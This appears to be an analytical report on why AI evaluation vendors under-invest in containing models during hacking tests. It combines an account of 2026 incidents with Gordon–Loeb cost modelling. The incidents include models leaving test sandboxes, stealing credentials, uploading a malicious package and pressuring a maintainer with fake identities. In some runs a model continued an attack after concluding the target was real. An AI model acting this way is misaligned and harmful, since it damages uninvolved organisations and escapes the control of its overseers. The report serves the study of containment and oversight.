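# Incentives for AI evaluation vendors to invest in containment

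## What AI evaluation vendors sell and why their tests need containment

AI assurance services check claims about an AI system for people who rely on those claims. An employer who buys a hiring tool may want evidence that it treats applicants fairly, and a regulator may want to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a computer network. Few of these people have the access or expertise to check this themselves, so they rely on others to test, audit or certify the system.

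An AI evaluation vendor is an outside firm that tests AI models, usually for a fee from the model's developer. Some vendors test for dangerous abilities such as hacking by having the model try to break into a computer system. That system should be a fake, but in 2026 models from several developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests run with one vendor, Irregular. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has counted four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access.

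### Document review and live testing

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides the main products of British AI assurance suppliers into two groups. One is consulting, training and procedural help, and the other is technical tools that assess AI systems. Accreditation might become another line of business, but in November 2024 the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

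Researchers do not agree on what to call the work these vendors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as a general term that covers evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, and verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives others confidence in a claim or in compliance with a standard. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows its terms from accounting. In that paper, an audit looks at a system's results, mostly after its release, while assurance also looks at how people designed and built the system, and can begin much earlier.

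Neither vocabulary separates work that could harm outsiders from work that could not. To judge that risk, it matters whether the supplier runs a capable model that can act on other computers. The method that Kim and colleagues propose mostly doesn't involve running one. An assessor interviews the people responsible for a system, examines its data, models and experimental results, scores the findings against a table of good practice and writes a report with recommendations. The researchers tried this on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. A careless assessor could miss a fault or leak a client's secrets, but could not break into anyone's database through interviews and reading.

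In a hacking test, the model issues commands that software carries out, and if the network has an opening, those commands can reach machines that belong to other people. Tests in which a model only answers written questions are more like document review, because the output goes only to the person or program that scores it.

### Who does the testing, and how large the market is

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Commercial vendors, nonprofits and government institutes all test such systems. Irregular is a commercial vendor whose customers include several leading developers. The nonprofits include METR; Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models; and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. The government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards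 and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes are not vendors, since they do not sell their tests, but they run the same kinds of model and face the same problem of physically containing them.

The most detailed official figures on the wider market are British. DSIT's 2024 study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of what an industry contributes to the economy. Only 84 of those firms specialised in AI assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion of the value added. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 AI adopters that did assurance in-house. A government study had identified only 17 specialists in 2023.

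DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the estimate of about £1 billion and adds that independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The 2024 study projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at its recent pace, but the roadmap forecasts £18.8 billion for that year if barriers to AI adoption come down. *One year on* (2026), which the trade association techUK wrote for an industry meeting that September, still uses the 2024 baseline, citing value added of over £1 billion along with the £18.8 billion forecast. The figure for today's market is therefore a 2024 estimate, and the larger forecast reflects hopes for AI adoption more than current sales.

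Very little of this is frontier testing. The specialist firms in the study sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies. DSIT's categories do not isolate frontier testing, so headcount is a better guide to its size. Brundage and colleagues put dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI at "only a few hundred" full-time employees, concentrated in nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR at between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Three hundred people would be about 2 per cent of the UK's assurance workforce, and not all of those few hundred are in the UK. The billion-pound value-added figure is therefore not the revenue of companies like Irregular, and because it covers only commercial firms, it also leaves out the nonprofits and institutes that do much of the testing.

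### How a dangerous-capability test works

The established trade closest to AI evaluation is penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own network and report the weaknesses. In a dangerous-capability test, by contrast, the client's product attacks a mock target.

Work begins with a contract, which the vendor and developer almost always negotiate privately and keep confidential. It sets out what the vendor may test, what access it gets and what it may publish. The developer then gives the vendor access to the model, typically through an API, which lets the vendor send the model instructions and receive its output while the model stays on the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues found that this access rarely starts more than a few weeks before a model's launch.

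For a hacking test, the developer usually supplies the model with reduced safeguards. Publicly released models have classifiers, which are separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. The models are also trained to refuse harmful requests. A developer can switch off the classifiers but keep the safety training, as in the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For other tests, it can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has neither the classifiers nor the safety training.

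Lowering safeguards lets the vendor measure what the model can do. If an attack takes ten steps and a classifier blocks the second, the vendor learns that the classifier worked that time, but not whether the model could have completed the remaining eight. The developer needs to know this because the model's underlying ability determines how strong the released model's safeguards should be, and because attackers who get around those safeguards gain access to that ability. But lowering safeguards also removes protections that would otherwise stop the model from attacking a real company. Anthropic accepts that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

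Next the vendor builds the target. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which human security specialists also use for training. The vendor hides secret information, called the flag, on another machine in the network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. More elaborate tests imitate a whole attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one in which the model assists a malicious employee at a medium-sized company. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, learn its way around, extract data from a production database and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers invented and named the company and placed its computers at addresses inside Irregular's own network.

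The vendor then runs the tests. In each run, the model reads its instructions and issues a command, the vendor's software executes the command on a test machine and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. A run can last hundreds of turns. A single run is weak evidence, since a model may fail one attempt and succeed at another, so Irregular typically carries out at least thousands of simulations before a release. It varies the settings between them and includes an older or different model as a baseline. The usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours.

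Those numbers make supervision difficult. If a job had 2,000 runs of 200 turns each, the vendor would have 400,000 actions to check in two or three days. Ordinary security software is little help because it looks for signs of an attack, and almost everything in these logs is an attack. A monitor has to pick out the few actions aimed at the wrong target.

After the evaluation, the vendor reports its findings to the developer, which uses them to design safeguards and decide whether to release the model. The public may see a paragraph or two in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Only some system cards name the outside testers.

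### Containment, and the case for an open connection

Containment means the controls that keep a model under test from affecting anything outside the test. A containment failure is any event in which the model acts on real systems or people outside the intended scope, whether or not it defeated a barrier on the way. Similarly, a bullet that leaves a shooting range endangers the neighbours whether it went through the earth bank behind the targets or through a gap where no bank was built.

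Vendors can seldom cut off the network entirely, because the test machines need to reach the model on the developer's servers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to allow that connection and, by default, no other. The test should run in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and someone should verify its settings before every evaluation. The vendor should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, to find the weak points. The instructions should state which targets are allowed, and a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and end any run that strays. Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another way to finish the task, which can take it out of bounds.

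All of these measures take staff time, and some also make the tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations". Real attackers use the internet to research their victims and fetch tools. Isolating a model protects outsiders during the test, but the model may then fail at something it could do easily with internet access, and the developer would release it with safeguards too weak to protect other people.

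The argument is sound, though Irregular has an interest in making it, but it supports open connections only for particular tests. Most of Anthropic's hacking evaluations run without internet access. In Irregular's malicious-employee scenario, the target was inside the company's network, so the model did not need the internet to reach it. Some scenarios may still need a live connection. AISI, a government tester, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access in a cybersecurity test, during which the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's practices allow such exceptions, but it and the tester first try to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

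Realism creates another risk, even when the test environment is meant to be closed. Test designers make simulated targets look real, so a model that reaches a real target has no clear sign that it has left the simulation. If the network turns out to have an opening, the model may mistake a real company for part of the exercise and attack it.

### Who pays, and who has no contract

In a commercial test, the developer pays the vendor and receives a report. Assessment organisations in general rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, while taxpayers fund the government institutes. Developers mostly take part by choice, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to undergo outside evaluation. Even a nonprofit that takes no fee needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

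Customers, investors and the public are not parties to the contract, but they may benefit from what the test finds. Outsiders are worse off. An outsider is a person or organisation, other than the vendor or developer, that a test harms, such as a company whose website happens to share a name with the invented target. It has not agreed to the test, is not paid, does not receive the report, and probably does not know that the test is taking place.

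Economists call harm of this kind an externality, which is a harm or benefit that an activity brings to someone with no say in it and no payment for it. In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind DSIT's market estimates, lists four barriers that keep the assurance market below its potential: positive externalities, information asymmetries, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. A hacking test can produce both good and bad externalities, since a good test makes the released model safer for people who didn't pay for it, and a badly contained one can damage an uninvolved company.

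A related problem is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss and cannot observe the care taken. A driver with full damage cover on a rental car may squeeze into a parking space that he would avoid in his own car, since the rental company pays for the scratch and never sees how he parks. A vendor faces a similar temptation to skip an extra day of checking network settings before a test. The vendor bears the extra wages and the delay to its report, but much of the protection goes to outsiders, who cannot see whether anyone did the checking. Unlike the driver, though, the vendor can lose customers if a break-in comes to light.

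## The 2026 containment failures and who bore the harm

From January 2026 onwards, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests run with Irregular. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models they had no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that ran or bought the tests. Those companies have kept the victims' names private, so there is little independent evidence of the damage.

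### Irregular's test environment

Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. When Claude came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July.

Irregular's own account focuses on the malicious-employee scenario. Its engineers usually check that an invented company name does not belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain with the same name. The instructions included the internal addresses of the mock company's machines, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed on those machines. In a handful of runs, models from several developers attacked the real domain instead. One model moved on to another site with a similar name, where it obtained publicly posted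 credentials.

Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even a rate that low can matter when a vendor runs thousands of simulations. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a vendor that ran 5,000 before each release would average one incident every two releases.

### What Anthropic found

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents at three different organisations, spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

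Four of the six runs affected the company that shared its name with the invented target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

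In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. The company had no connection to the test scenario, and the model had not specifically targeted it.

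In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its intended target. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was real.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusions. PyPI's automated security had removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the attack only through its own review. Without that review, the victims might never have discovered the intrusions or who was responsible.

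The July count was also too low because it left out a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that Anthropic's first review had missed a separate batch of transcripts. The model retrieved stored passwords, changed account settings and accessed personal data, according to a summary by the threat-intelligence site OffSeq. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* counts seven runs across four incidents, including this one.

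Anthropic found the January incident only in August, after widening its search to about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and on 9 September it reported finding no other cases of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic has found its own serious cases, but it does not rule out milder ones, and it covers only Anthropic's models.

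### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August. OpenAI's model had mistaken a real website for the invented target because they had the same name, exploited a basic weakness, and found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular's investigation had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but the audit was still under way.

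On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service after Irregular's misconfiguration gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and one of them said it had changed the victim's internal systems. A change to a live system can cost more to fix than a stolen password, but only one anonymous source reported the changes.

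The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter with questions about Meta's containment, its detection of unusual activity and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards. The letter mentions Irregular's misconfiguration but addresses these questions to the developer.

Two days after Meta's disclosure, a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any other clients. A spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and declined to give further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

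On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also broken into three companies' systems in May. An Irregular spokesperson then said that the company had notified all "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). If Google was among them, Irregular already knew about the Gemini incidents when it declined to answer on 7 August. Irregular says it waited for customers to comment before releasing its own report, out of respect for their disclosure processes.

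Google described the mildest outcome of the four developers. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had used public information and guessed login credentials to access three websites that it treated as authorised targets. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and the companies suffered no damage. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from them. Google also said that it had made sure the three companies knew. The companies have not publicly confirmed any of this, and they would still have had to check their systems and replace the compromised passwords.

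### Who knew what, and when

The table follows the Irregular cases from the earliest known intrusion to Google's confirmation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an organisation's system. |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later reports in July takes place. |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems. |
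| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face. |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its hacking evaluations the same day. |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents. |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations. |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings. |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account. |
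| 5 August | Meta discloses its incident. |
| 7 August | Irregular declines to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident. |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident. |
| 18 September | Google confirms the May incidents. |

Irregular learned of the fault in its own test environment from a customer. It later identified incidents involving other developers' models and notified those developers. But the January intrusion had gone undiscovered for about seven months, and Google's confirmation came seven weeks after Anthropic's first report.

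The published dates do not all agree. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May. That matches Google's account, but Anthropic's earliest case was in January. OpenAI described its tests only as recent.

### One incident or several

Irregular says the four developers disclosed the same underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, and that these were "not materially separate incidents". Constantin largely accepts this. If so, the events show a problem at one supplier. Four independent failures would have suggested that several developers were losing control of their models.

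Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with a single scenario. Anthropic wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario, and it mentions a clash of company names in only one incident. Google's incidents do not fully fit a single scenario either, because Irregular describes attacks on one real domain and a detour to one other site, but Gemini accessed the systems of three companies.

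The accounts fit together better if the shared issue was the open internet connection, because one fault at one vendor would then have led to several separate break-ins. The developers' figures add up to nine victims: four for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The true number is probably lower, because Irregular says that models from different customers attacked the same domain, but the total also leaves out anyone else whose systems ran the malicious package from PyPI.

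The companies also describe the connection differently. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration in a test that should have been isolated. Anthropic also uses that word, but mentions a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. A misconfiguration and an unclear agreement would require different fixes, but the outsiders had no part in either.

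### AISI's test with deliberate internet access

AISI, the UK government's AI tester, had a containment failure during a test in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, using seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access to make the test more realistic and had switched off the developers' classifiers.

Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs AISI conducted with it, or about one in five.

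This rate is far higher than the one Anthropic found in its own review, but the two rates do not measure how careful each tester was. AISI's rate comes from one difficult challenge with an intentionally open connection, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. Anthropic's rate comes from a large collection of tests, most of which may never have given the model a reason to leave.

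In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and made attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI said that this setup did not work and that there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

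AISI detected the problem itself on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. Some of the activity had begun three days earlier. This was still much faster than in the Irregular cases, where months passed, though AISI was relying on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering the incident.

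AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect. The attempt also took up people's time. The maintainer had to deal with the malicious code, a member of the public examined it in an isolated environment, and GitHub, which hosted the project, helped clean up and notify users. The burden was small, but it fell on people who had not agreed to the test. AISI concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

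### OpenAI's internal test and Hugging Face

No vendor was involved in the failure that prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI was testing, on its own infrastructure, how well its own models could exploit software weaknesses. It had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they got past the controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names an unreleased research model as the main source of the activity.

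OpenAI had earlier warnings. Models gained unauthorised internet access during training in late May, and an internal team observed some of this activity, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn of its significance. After repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. By 8 July the models had regained internet access, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face.

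OpenAI's agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In the process, a model took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, an AI cloud provider. The damage may extend further, since The Next Web later reported that researchers had found OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

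Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI says that its investigation connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on an OpenAI conference talk, Willison (2026) adds that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had the skill to detect the attack and made it public, which prompted the reviews at other developers. The smaller organisations in the Irregular cases gave no such warning.

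OpenAI also bore some of the harm. The models caused an outage in an internal software service and gained administrator access to a research cluster, and OpenAI delayed some training runs while it responded. Customer data and products were unaffected. Containment failed even though OpenAI, which both ran the test and owned much of what was at risk, had more reason than an outside vendor to prevent this.

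### The Kimi K3 test

A case from August shows how loosely people use the word "escape". Frontier Security, a US startup, was testing Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download. The model was supposed to solve security challenges without outside access. It found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's files and searched them for answers. Frontier said the model did not compromise any outside target, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026).

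Press reports differed on whose environment had failed. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described a sandbox "from" AISI. But AISI had only supplied Inspect, a free software framework for building tests. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" because users are responsible for configuring the tool. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) also attributes the opening to a misconfiguration.

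Both sides agree on enough to include the case. Kimi K3 used a real service outside the intended test, which makes this a containment failure, though a minor one. Frontier bore the main loss, because a model that looks up the answers produces a useless score. A tester has a direct commercial reason to prevent that kind of failure, but less reason to prevent one that damages somebody else's database and leaves the score intact.

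### Who bore the harm

In the Irregular cases, the break-ins harmed outsiders, while the vendor and the developers faced consequences such as halted tests, long reviews and bad publicity.

| Case | Who ran the test | Type of failure | Known harm | Who bore it | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Irregular and Anthropic | Unintended internet access | Stolen credentials; access to company databases and personal data; malicious package run on 15 systems | Four outside organisations and owners of other affected systems | Anthropic, in later reviews |
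| OpenAI model | Irregular | Unintended internet access | Website exploited and its credentials used | The website's owner | Irregular, which notified OpenAI |
| Meta model | Irregular | Unintended internet access | Company's service exploited; internal systems reportedly changed | An unnamed company | Irregular says it notified the relevant developers |
| Gemini | Irregular | Unintended internet access | Unauthorised access to three companies' systems; no damage, according to Google | Three outside companies | Irregular says it notified the relevant developers |
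| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Intentional internet access, used outside the permitted scope | No resulting harm found; time spent on response and clean-up | An open-source maintainer, GitHub and some of its users | AISI's security team |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Models defeated internet controls | Servers compromised, private data obtained and internal systems disrupted | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI |
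| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Unintended internet access | Invalid test results; no outside target compromised | Frontier Security | Frontier Security |

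## How much containment a vendor will buy when outsiders bear the harm

A vendor that considers only its own costs will spend on containment as long as each extra dollar saves it at least a dollar in expected losses. In the Irregular cases, though, the break-ins happened to outsiders. Unless the vendor has to pay for outsiders' losses, it has no financial reason to count them, so it will spend less than outsiders would like. Economists can estimate how much less with a formula from ordinary cybersecurity.

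### The Gordon–Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses three numbers. The threat probability, t, is the chance that someone attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further security. The loss, λ, is what a breach costs the firm. They multiply t by λ to get L, so the expected loss before any new spending is vL. For example, if an attack has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, and a breach costs $1 million, the expected loss is $200,000.

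The firm can spend an amount z to make a successful attack less likely. The breach probability function, S(z, v), gives the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that S equals v when the firm spends nothing, and that each additional dollar lowers S by less than the previous one. No finite amount of spending reduces S to zero unless v is zero.

The firm's net benefit is the fall in its expected loss minus what it spent:

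[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

As long as some spending is worthwhile, this is largest where

−S′(z, v) × L = 1

Here S′ is the slope of S, the change in breach probability for each extra dollar spent. In words, the firm should stop spending when the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar. If the first dollar lowers it by less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

To calculate amounts, Gordon and Loeb had to choose a shape for S. They tried two families of functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how effective the spending is. For both, they proved that the best budget is always less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. A firm that expects to lose $1 million should therefore spend no more than about $368,000. The best budget is often much lower. In the first family, it never exceeds 25 per cent of the expected loss when β is 1.

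### Exceptions to the 37 per cent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that meets their assumptions. It does not, but Lelarge proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) that it holds for any log-convex function, meaning one in which each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits the mathematician Baryshnikov with an independent proof.

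To prove the bound, suppose a firm has spent the optimal amount, z, and still has an expected loss of R. The last dollar spent reduced the expected loss by one dollar, so it removed a share 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share of the loss remaining at the time, so the original expected loss was at least R × e^(z/R). Spending as a fraction of the original expected loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which never exceeds 1/e.

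Lelarge also explains why a real firm might face such a function. A firm that can buy several independent protections, each of which stops a certain share of attacks, will buy the best value first, so later purchases remove a smaller share of the risk for the same money.

The exceptions arise when a firm can remove the risk completely. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) studied functions in which a fixed sum does this. As spending approaches that sum, each dollar removes a growing share of the remaining risk. Willemson showed that the best budget could then approach 50 per cent of the expected loss, and that a slightly altered version of the function would still satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. After relaxing one condition on the curve's smoothness, Willemson found cases close to 100 per cent. Kjell Hausken's earlier counterexamples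 departed further from the original assumptions.

Containment could follow either pattern. Several monitors that each catch some stray runs would fit Lelarge's description. Removing a network connection is more like Willemson's case, because it closes one route entirely at a fixed price. A vendor that expected to lose $400,000 and could eliminate the risk for $390,000 should spend the money, even though it is almost 98 per cent of the expected loss. The 37 per cent figure is therefore a poor test of whether a particular vendor has spent enough.

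### Adding the outsiders' losses

The original formula counts only the firm's own losses. In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added the losses of others. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) summarises the extended version, in which the total cost of a breach is the firm's private loss plus the losses of others (the externality). Using this total in the formula instead of the private loss gives the best budget for society.

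Harm to outsiders doesn't change the budget that is best for the firm, which economists call the private optimum. It does raise the social optimum, the budget that minimises everyone's combined costs, whenever outsiders stand to lose enough to justify more protection. The US Council of Economic Advisers (2018) used this reasoning in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* to argue that private companies may rationally invest too little in cybersecurity.

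The gap is likely to be wider for evaluation vendors than for most companies. When criminals break into a shop's database, the shop has to repair its systems and may lose sales, so it has a strong reason to protect the database even if it ignores its customers' losses. In a containment failure, the vendor is running the attacker, and the damaged system belongs to someone else. The vendor's own losses are mostly indirect, such as the cost of an investigation, a pause in testing and lost clients.

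### A worked example

Suppose that a vendor has a 20 per cent chance of a serious containment failure each year if it spends nothing on prevention. If it spends z dollars a year, the probability falls to

0.2 / (1 + z/100,000)

A failure costs the vendor $2 million and outsiders $16 million. These figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real vendor. The function for the probability of failure belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family, with v = 0.2, α = 1/100,000 and β = 1. The value of v already accounts for the chance that a model tries to leave the test.

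The table gives the expected yearly costs at several levels of spending. The vendor's cost is its spending plus its own expected loss.

| Spending | Chance of failure | Vendor's cost | Outsiders' expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $400,000 | $3.2m | $3.6m |
| $100,000 | 10% | $300,000 | $1.6m | $1.9m |
| $200,000 | 6.7% | $333,000 | $1.07m | $1.4m |
| $500,000 | 3.3% | $567,000 | $533,000 | $1.1m |
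| $900,000 | 2% | $940,000 | $320,000 | $1.26m |

The vendor will spend $100,000 on containment because that minimizes its own cost. Spending $500,000 would minimize the total cost, which includes outsiders' losses. Spending only $100,000 instead triples the chance of a failure and raises the total expected cost from $1.1 million to $1.9 million. Spending $900,000 would be too much even when everyone's losses count, because the additional $400,000 would prevent only $240,000 of expected harm.

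Both results follow from Gordon and Loeb's stopping rule. For this function, the best budget satisfies

1 + z/100,000 = √(0.2 × loss/100,000)

With the vendor's loss of $2 million, the right side is √4, or 2, so z is $100,000. With the total loss of $18 million, the right side is √36, or 6, so z is $500,000. At the vendor's stopping point, one more dollar spent on containment would save the vendor one dollar and outsiders eight dollars.

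A careful vendor that knows the odds exactly would still choose to spend $100,000, which cuts those odds in half. That budget is 25 per cent of its expected loss without protection, the largest share that a purely self-interested vendor would ever spend with this function. Spending $500,000 out of concern for outsiders would leave it about $267,000 a year worse off.

### Changing the assumptions

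The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the second row, containment is less effective, so the vendor must spend $400,000 instead of $100,000 to halve the original risk.

| Assumption | Vendor's choice | Social optimum | Total cost at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100,000; 10% chance of failure | $500,000; 3.3% | $1.9m and $1.1m |
| Less effective spending | $0; 20% | $800,000; 6.7% | $3.6m and $2.0m |
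| Outsiders lose $2.5m | $100,000; 10% | $200,000; 6.7% | $550,000 and $500,000 |
| Outsiders lose $160m | $100,000; 10% | $1.7m; 1.1% | $16.3m and $3.5m |

When each dollar of containment reduces risk by less, the vendor spends nothing, while the best budget for society rises. The first dollar now saves the vendor at most a dollar, so it has no reason to start spending. With outsiders' losses included, that dollar saves nine dollars, and it takes more spending to bring the risk down to a sensible level. Skipping containment can therefore be wrong even when the vendor is right that it would be too expensive for its own accounts.

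The vendor makes the same choice in the first, third and last rows, although outsiders lose 64 times as much in the last row as in the third. This self-interested choice is nearly right when outsiders lose $2.5 million, wasting only $50,000 a year, but it wastes $12.8 million when they lose $160 million.

For this function, if the vendor spends anything on containment, its chance of failure equals the socially best chance multiplied by the square root of the total loss divided by the vendor's own loss. In the original example, the total loss is nine times the vendor's, so failure is three times as likely as is socially best. The most useful facts about a real vendor would therefore be the total loss a failure could cause and how much of it the vendor would have to pay.

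### Clients' secrets and outsiders' systems

Besides outsiders, a vendor has to protect the credentials that give access to a developer's unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards lowered, and the results of confidential tests. If it leaked any of these, the developer could end the contract, refuse to share its next model and warn other developers, but an outsider harmed by the vendor has no contract to end.

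It follows that a vendor should protect its clients' secrets and model access better than it protects outsiders, even when the possible harm is the same, a prediction researchers can test. Suppose a leak of model access would also do $18 million of damage and the vendor could prevent it on the same terms as in the worked example. If the client could make the vendor bear $8 million of this loss, the vendor would spend $300,000 and cut the chance of a leak to 5 per cent. It would still spend only $100,000 to protect outsiders, who would face a 10 per cent chance of harm.

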